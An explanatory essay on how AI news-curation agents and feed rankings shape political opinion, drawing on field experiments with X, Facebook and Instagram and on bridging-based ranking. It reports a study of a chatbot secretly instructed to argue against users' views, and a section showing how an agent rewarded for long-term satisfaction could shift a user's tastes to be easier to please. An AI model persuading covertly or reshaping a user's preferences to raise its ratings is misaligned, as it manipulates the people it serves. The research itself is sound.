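An audit can show that an agent favours one side, but not whether this changes anybody's opinions. A filter can change opinions without stating anything false, through what it shows and what it leaves out.

Suppose the government proposes to let hospitals import medicines from more countries, and Marta's agent finds 20 accurate posts about the plan. Ten give reasons in favour, such as fewer shortages, and ten give reasons against, such as weaker checks on quality. One filter might show her only the posts in favour, and another only the posts against. A fact-checker would rate the two filters equally accurate.

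If Marta starts out undecided about a plan and each post shifts her odds by a factor of 1.2, reading ten posts in favour and ten against leaves her at 50%. If her filter showed her only the ten favourable posts, she would be 86% confident that the plan is good (1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2, and odds of 6.2 to 1 are 86%). If it showed her only the other ten, she would be at 14%. She could correct for this if she knew what the filter had left out.

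Persuasion differs from selection because it gives the reader an argument that she can examine and may recognise as an attempt to change her mind. Selection can also happen without anyone intending it, as when a feed shows more of whatever gets replies. The calculation exaggerates the likely effect, since most people already have opinions and other sources of news. Field experiments give a better idea of how large the effect is.

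### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. During the 2024 American election campaign, a browser extension rearranged the "For You" feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as polarizing if it had at least four.

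The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next week, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some users and, for others, added polarizing posts that matched their politics. Each group had its own control group. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The team equates each change to at least three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true increase in warmth could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the team found no lasting effect in the survey afterwards.

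Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. Users could still find the posts by scrolling far enough, unlike in the experiment that hid toxic posts and left people lonelier. The early version of the paper found no significant change in how much people used X. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and liked fewer posts.

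### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last in a larger experiment. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X in desktop browsers saw either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. The last column shows the change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The measure also included how comfortable people were having friends on the other side.

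| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but chance could explain it |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took a conservative position | Lower, but chance could explain it |
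| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, but chance could explain it |
| Add News | Added news on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that drop, the gap between people's feelings toward the two sides narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side.

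This effect is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect. The experiment was also too small to show which ranking worked best, according to the team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

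The rankings cut daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

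Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the ranking would also apply on phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds can't test it.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

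*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

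Turning the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The changes seem to have been mainly among Republicans and independents. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither turning it on nor turning it off changed affective polarization or which party people supported.

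The team's explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People new to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who left the algorithm kept following the same accounts, so much of its influence remained.

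This explanation fits the data, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The chronological feed wasn't the default, so its users had chosen it, and people who want that kind of control may react differently to an algorithm.

The result complicates the advice that an agent should learn from the accounts Marta follows. If X's algorithm led her to some of those accounts, the agent will reproduce some of the algorithm's choices even if she never opens X again.

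### Why Facebook and Instagram gave different results

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, conducted with Meta around the 2020 American election, that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. But their political knowledge, opinions and feelings toward the other party didn't change significantly.

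*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36% of what the users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

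The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues moved down everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and most of what replaced it came from politically neutral sources. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off. Switching off the algorithm on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

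Politics made up about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw in 2020, but nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. A change in ranking therefore affects more political material on X than on Facebook.

Some of these results may not actually conflict. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that size, so both results could be correct. The studies also measured different things, and X's algorithm changed opinions about policy without changing how people felt about the other party.

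None of these experiments tested a curation agent. Researchers or platforms set the rankings, and 74% of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study noticed no effect on their experience. Marta, by contrast, would know she had asked for no party politics and might allow for what she was missing. She might also trust the feed more because she had designed it herself.

### A chatbot that argued in secret

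An agent that writes summaries or answers questions can add its own arguments, and its maker could tell it to do so secretly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. A control group had neither.

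The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which chance could explain. A broader measure of opinion did shift slightly, by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points, but the team measured that change immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded. In a separate test about social media, about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

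The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who were likely to give it more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as others but were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

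These results are less reassuring about curation agents than about chatbots. An agent that selects news makes a political choice whenever it picks between two articles about the import plan, even if the user never brings up politics, and its omissions are hard to notice. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot drawing on biased sources might have a larger effect than theirs did. But their experiment also gives reason not to assume that frequent small doses add up.

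### Making the user easier to satisfy

An agent might also change its user's tastes without promoting any particular opinion. If a developer rewards an agent for satisfying its user, the agent can improve its score by finding things she already likes or by shifting her tastes toward things that are easy to find.

Suppose Marta rates her digest from 0 to 10 each week. She gives a varied digest a 7, because her interests are hard to predict. If the digest instead has more and more posts about corrupt drug companies, she gives it a 6 for the first five weeks, while she gets used to it, and then a 9, because she has come to want those posts. Over 20 weeks, the varied digest gets 7 × 20 = 140 points and the narrow one gets 6 × 5 + 9 × 15 = 165. By her original standards, she might have given the later narrow digests only a 4, which would make the narrow digest's total 6 × 5 + 4 × 15 = 90.

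An agent optimized only for next week's rating would choose the varied digest. The risk arises when the developer rewards the agent for users' satisfaction over months. It can also arise without long-term training, if a company tests several versions of its agent and keeps the one whose users are happiest after 20 weeks. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to change users' tastes. Asking Marta a few days later whether a post was worthwhile wouldn't prevent it, because by then her answers would reflect her new tastes.

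The argument depends on three assumptions: that an agent can change people's tastes, that changed tastes are easier to satisfy, and that training or testing reveals this. There is some evidence for the first. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, and those with personalised models came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. In another study, X's algorithm changed whom people followed. But neither study shows a system learning to change people because that made them easier to please.

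Marta's agent could keep a dated copy of her original instructions and occasionally compare her current feed with them. It shouldn't treat every difference as harmful, since people also change for good reasons. If she learned that counterfeit medicines were circulating, for example, she would rightly want more posts about them. The agent could show her the original instructions beside the current feed and ask whether she is happy with the change, though her answer would reflect her changed views.

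### The fragmentation argument

A common fear about personal filters is that they will divide the public into groups that no longer see the same things. The argument has four steps:

1. People will ask for content that agrees with them.
2. Their agents will deliver it.
3. People will therefore see less in common.
4. Democracy will suffer as a result.

Some evidence supports the prediction that people will ask for content that agrees with them. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, they reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, users saw fewer tweets from the other political side.

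But many people would rather avoid politics altogether, according to research cited by Velez and colleagues. Marta's "no party politics" request removes posts from her own side as well as the other, which makes her less likely to end up in an echo chamber. Others want variety, including six of the ten people who tested Pilot. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which describes a way to add written requests to an ordinary recommender, raises the possibility that such requests can also remove hostile posts that nobody asked for. So the first step is true of some people, and mostly affects the political part of their feeds.

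Agents may select posts that match a user's politics even when nobody asks them to. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that a language model that matches new videos to a user's viewing history can also match the user's politics, because people on different sides use different language. For example, if the posts someone reads about imports often mention "red tape", an agent that looks for similar posts may find mostly posts from one side of the dispute.

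An instruction to include both sides could counteract this if the agent follows it. Most of the models Khan and colleagues tested favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, so a model used by millions of people could steer them toward the same sources. That would still be a bias, but it might reduce fragmentation by making feeds more alike.

**People will see less in common.** The typical American Facebook user already got 50% of their content from like-minded sources in 2020 and only 15% from the other side, according to Nyhan and colleagues. Most people's feeds were still mixed, since only about one in five users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) adds that many links to political news reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. An agent that hid everything from the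 other side would remove about one post in seven from the typical user's feed.

Personal agents could still reduce common exposure by filtering out popular posts. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm shows many people the same popular posts. If Marta's agent replaces these with notices from small wholesalers, her feed becomes more useful, but she has less to discuss with her neighbours. The third step is therefore plausible for popular culture and the day's talking points. It is less convincing for serious news, because X's algorithm already shows so little from news organisations that an agent asked for the main headlines could give people more in common.

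The claim that democracy will suffer has the weakest support of any step in the argument. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content on Facebook by about a third, and people didn't become less polarized. That doesn't show that increasing such content would be harmless, which the researchers chose not to test, partly for ethical reasons. Piccardi and colleagues added posts that matched people's politics, and those people felt colder toward the other party, but the posts were also hostile. A feed of calm arguments for one's own side may do less harm than one filled with attacks on the other side.

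More contact with the other side doesn't reliably reduce polarization. Piccardi and colleagues cite one experiment in which contact reduced polarization and another in which contact increased it. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which polarization grows because people encounter opposing views and recoil from them. According to the paper, controlled experiments have found little evidence of such recoil, so the model shows only what could happen if people reacted that way.

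Scholars also disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people less committed to democracy. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 496 articles that linked digital media to more political participation in some places, but also to less trust and more polarization, especially in established democracies.

The experiments can't show whether the fourth step happens, because they changed only some people's feeds. If most voters' agents hid party politics, a minister might stop explaining policies in public and instead write messages designed to get through the filters. Surveys of how warmly people feel toward each other also don't show whether neighbours who disagree have heard about the same events.

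### Bridging-based ranking

Two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had "bridging" in their names. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can disagree productively, deliberate or cooperate. The aim is to make conflict less destructive without making everyone agree.

One way to rank for bridging is to favour posts that people on both sides approve of. Suppose 60% of supporters of the import plan like an angry post about its opponents, but only 5% of opponents do. On each side, 30% like a second post explaining how inspectors would check imported medicines. Ranking by what a supporter is predicted to like puts the angry post first, by 60 to 30. Ranking by the average of the two sides also puts the angry post first, by 32.5 to 30. Ranking by the lower of the two figures puts the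 explanation first, by 30 to 5.

There is modest evidence that ranking posts by approval from both sides reduces hostility. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Diverse Approval algorithm came closest to this method, but chance could explain its effect. It also used a language model to predict what both sides would value instead of measuring their actual approval. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did better, but it ranked posts by their qualities instead of by who liked them. Moving outrage down may have mattered as much as moving constructive posts up.

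Approval from both sides is a poor test of whether a post is true or important. A warning that the import plan has a dangerous gap could annoy the plan's supporters and still be correct. Someone also has to choose which divide the ranking should bridge. A ranking that bridges Republicans and Democrats may not help with a dispute between nurses and hospital managers. Most of what Marta needs, such as shortage notices, doesn't take a side, so her agent should apply bridging only to political posts.

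Bridging can also conflict with an agent's loyalty to its user. If Marta's provider secretly adds posts that both parties like, it is influencing her through what it chooses to show her, even if it means well. The provider could use the same method to promote a policy it prefers. It should therefore offer bridging as a choice and explain what it changes.

Making bridging feeds optional would limit their effect on society, because people who enjoy hostile posts may be the least likely to choose them. Some members of Stray's team are nevertheless building tools that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds, according to their announcement. The project, called GreenEarth, could show who chooses a bridging feed and whether they keep using it, which an experiment that assigns rankings to users can't show.

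### Proposals for better debate

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, published a collection of ideas for making social media better suited to democratic debate. They argue that much of the harm comes from platforms built to maximise engagement, and that few people have seriously tried to build anything else. The collection proposes designs to try but does not report tests of them.

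Several of the paper's ideas would suit a curation agent. One is a summary of what a user has been reading and which topics and viewpoints are missing. This would address narrowing that nobody asked for, and Marta could use it to adjust her instructions. Another is a search that sorts posts by whether they support or oppose a position. The paper also proposes letting users instruct a feed in ordinary language, which Bonsai and Facebook's new controls already do.

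A "population-representative feed" would show opinions in proportion to how many users hold them. Suppose 70% of users hold moderate views on imports but write only 20% of the posts about them. The feed would give moderate posts 70% of the space, so each would appear about nine times as often as a post from the louder minority. This could correct a false impression that everyone is furious. But the platform would need to know what its silent users think, and its users may not resemble the country's voters. The feed would also give little space to minority views, even correct ones.

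The "devil's advocate" button needs less information about other people. It would show good arguments against whatever the user is reading, drawn from existing posts, an AI system or volunteers. The user decides when to see them, which avoids forcing opposing views on someone who has come to relax. But few people use optional controls, and those most confident in their views have the least reason to press the button. Marta's agent could make opposing arguments easier to find by adding one line under a contested story: "Ten posts argue against this plan." She would then know about the posts even if she chose not to read them.
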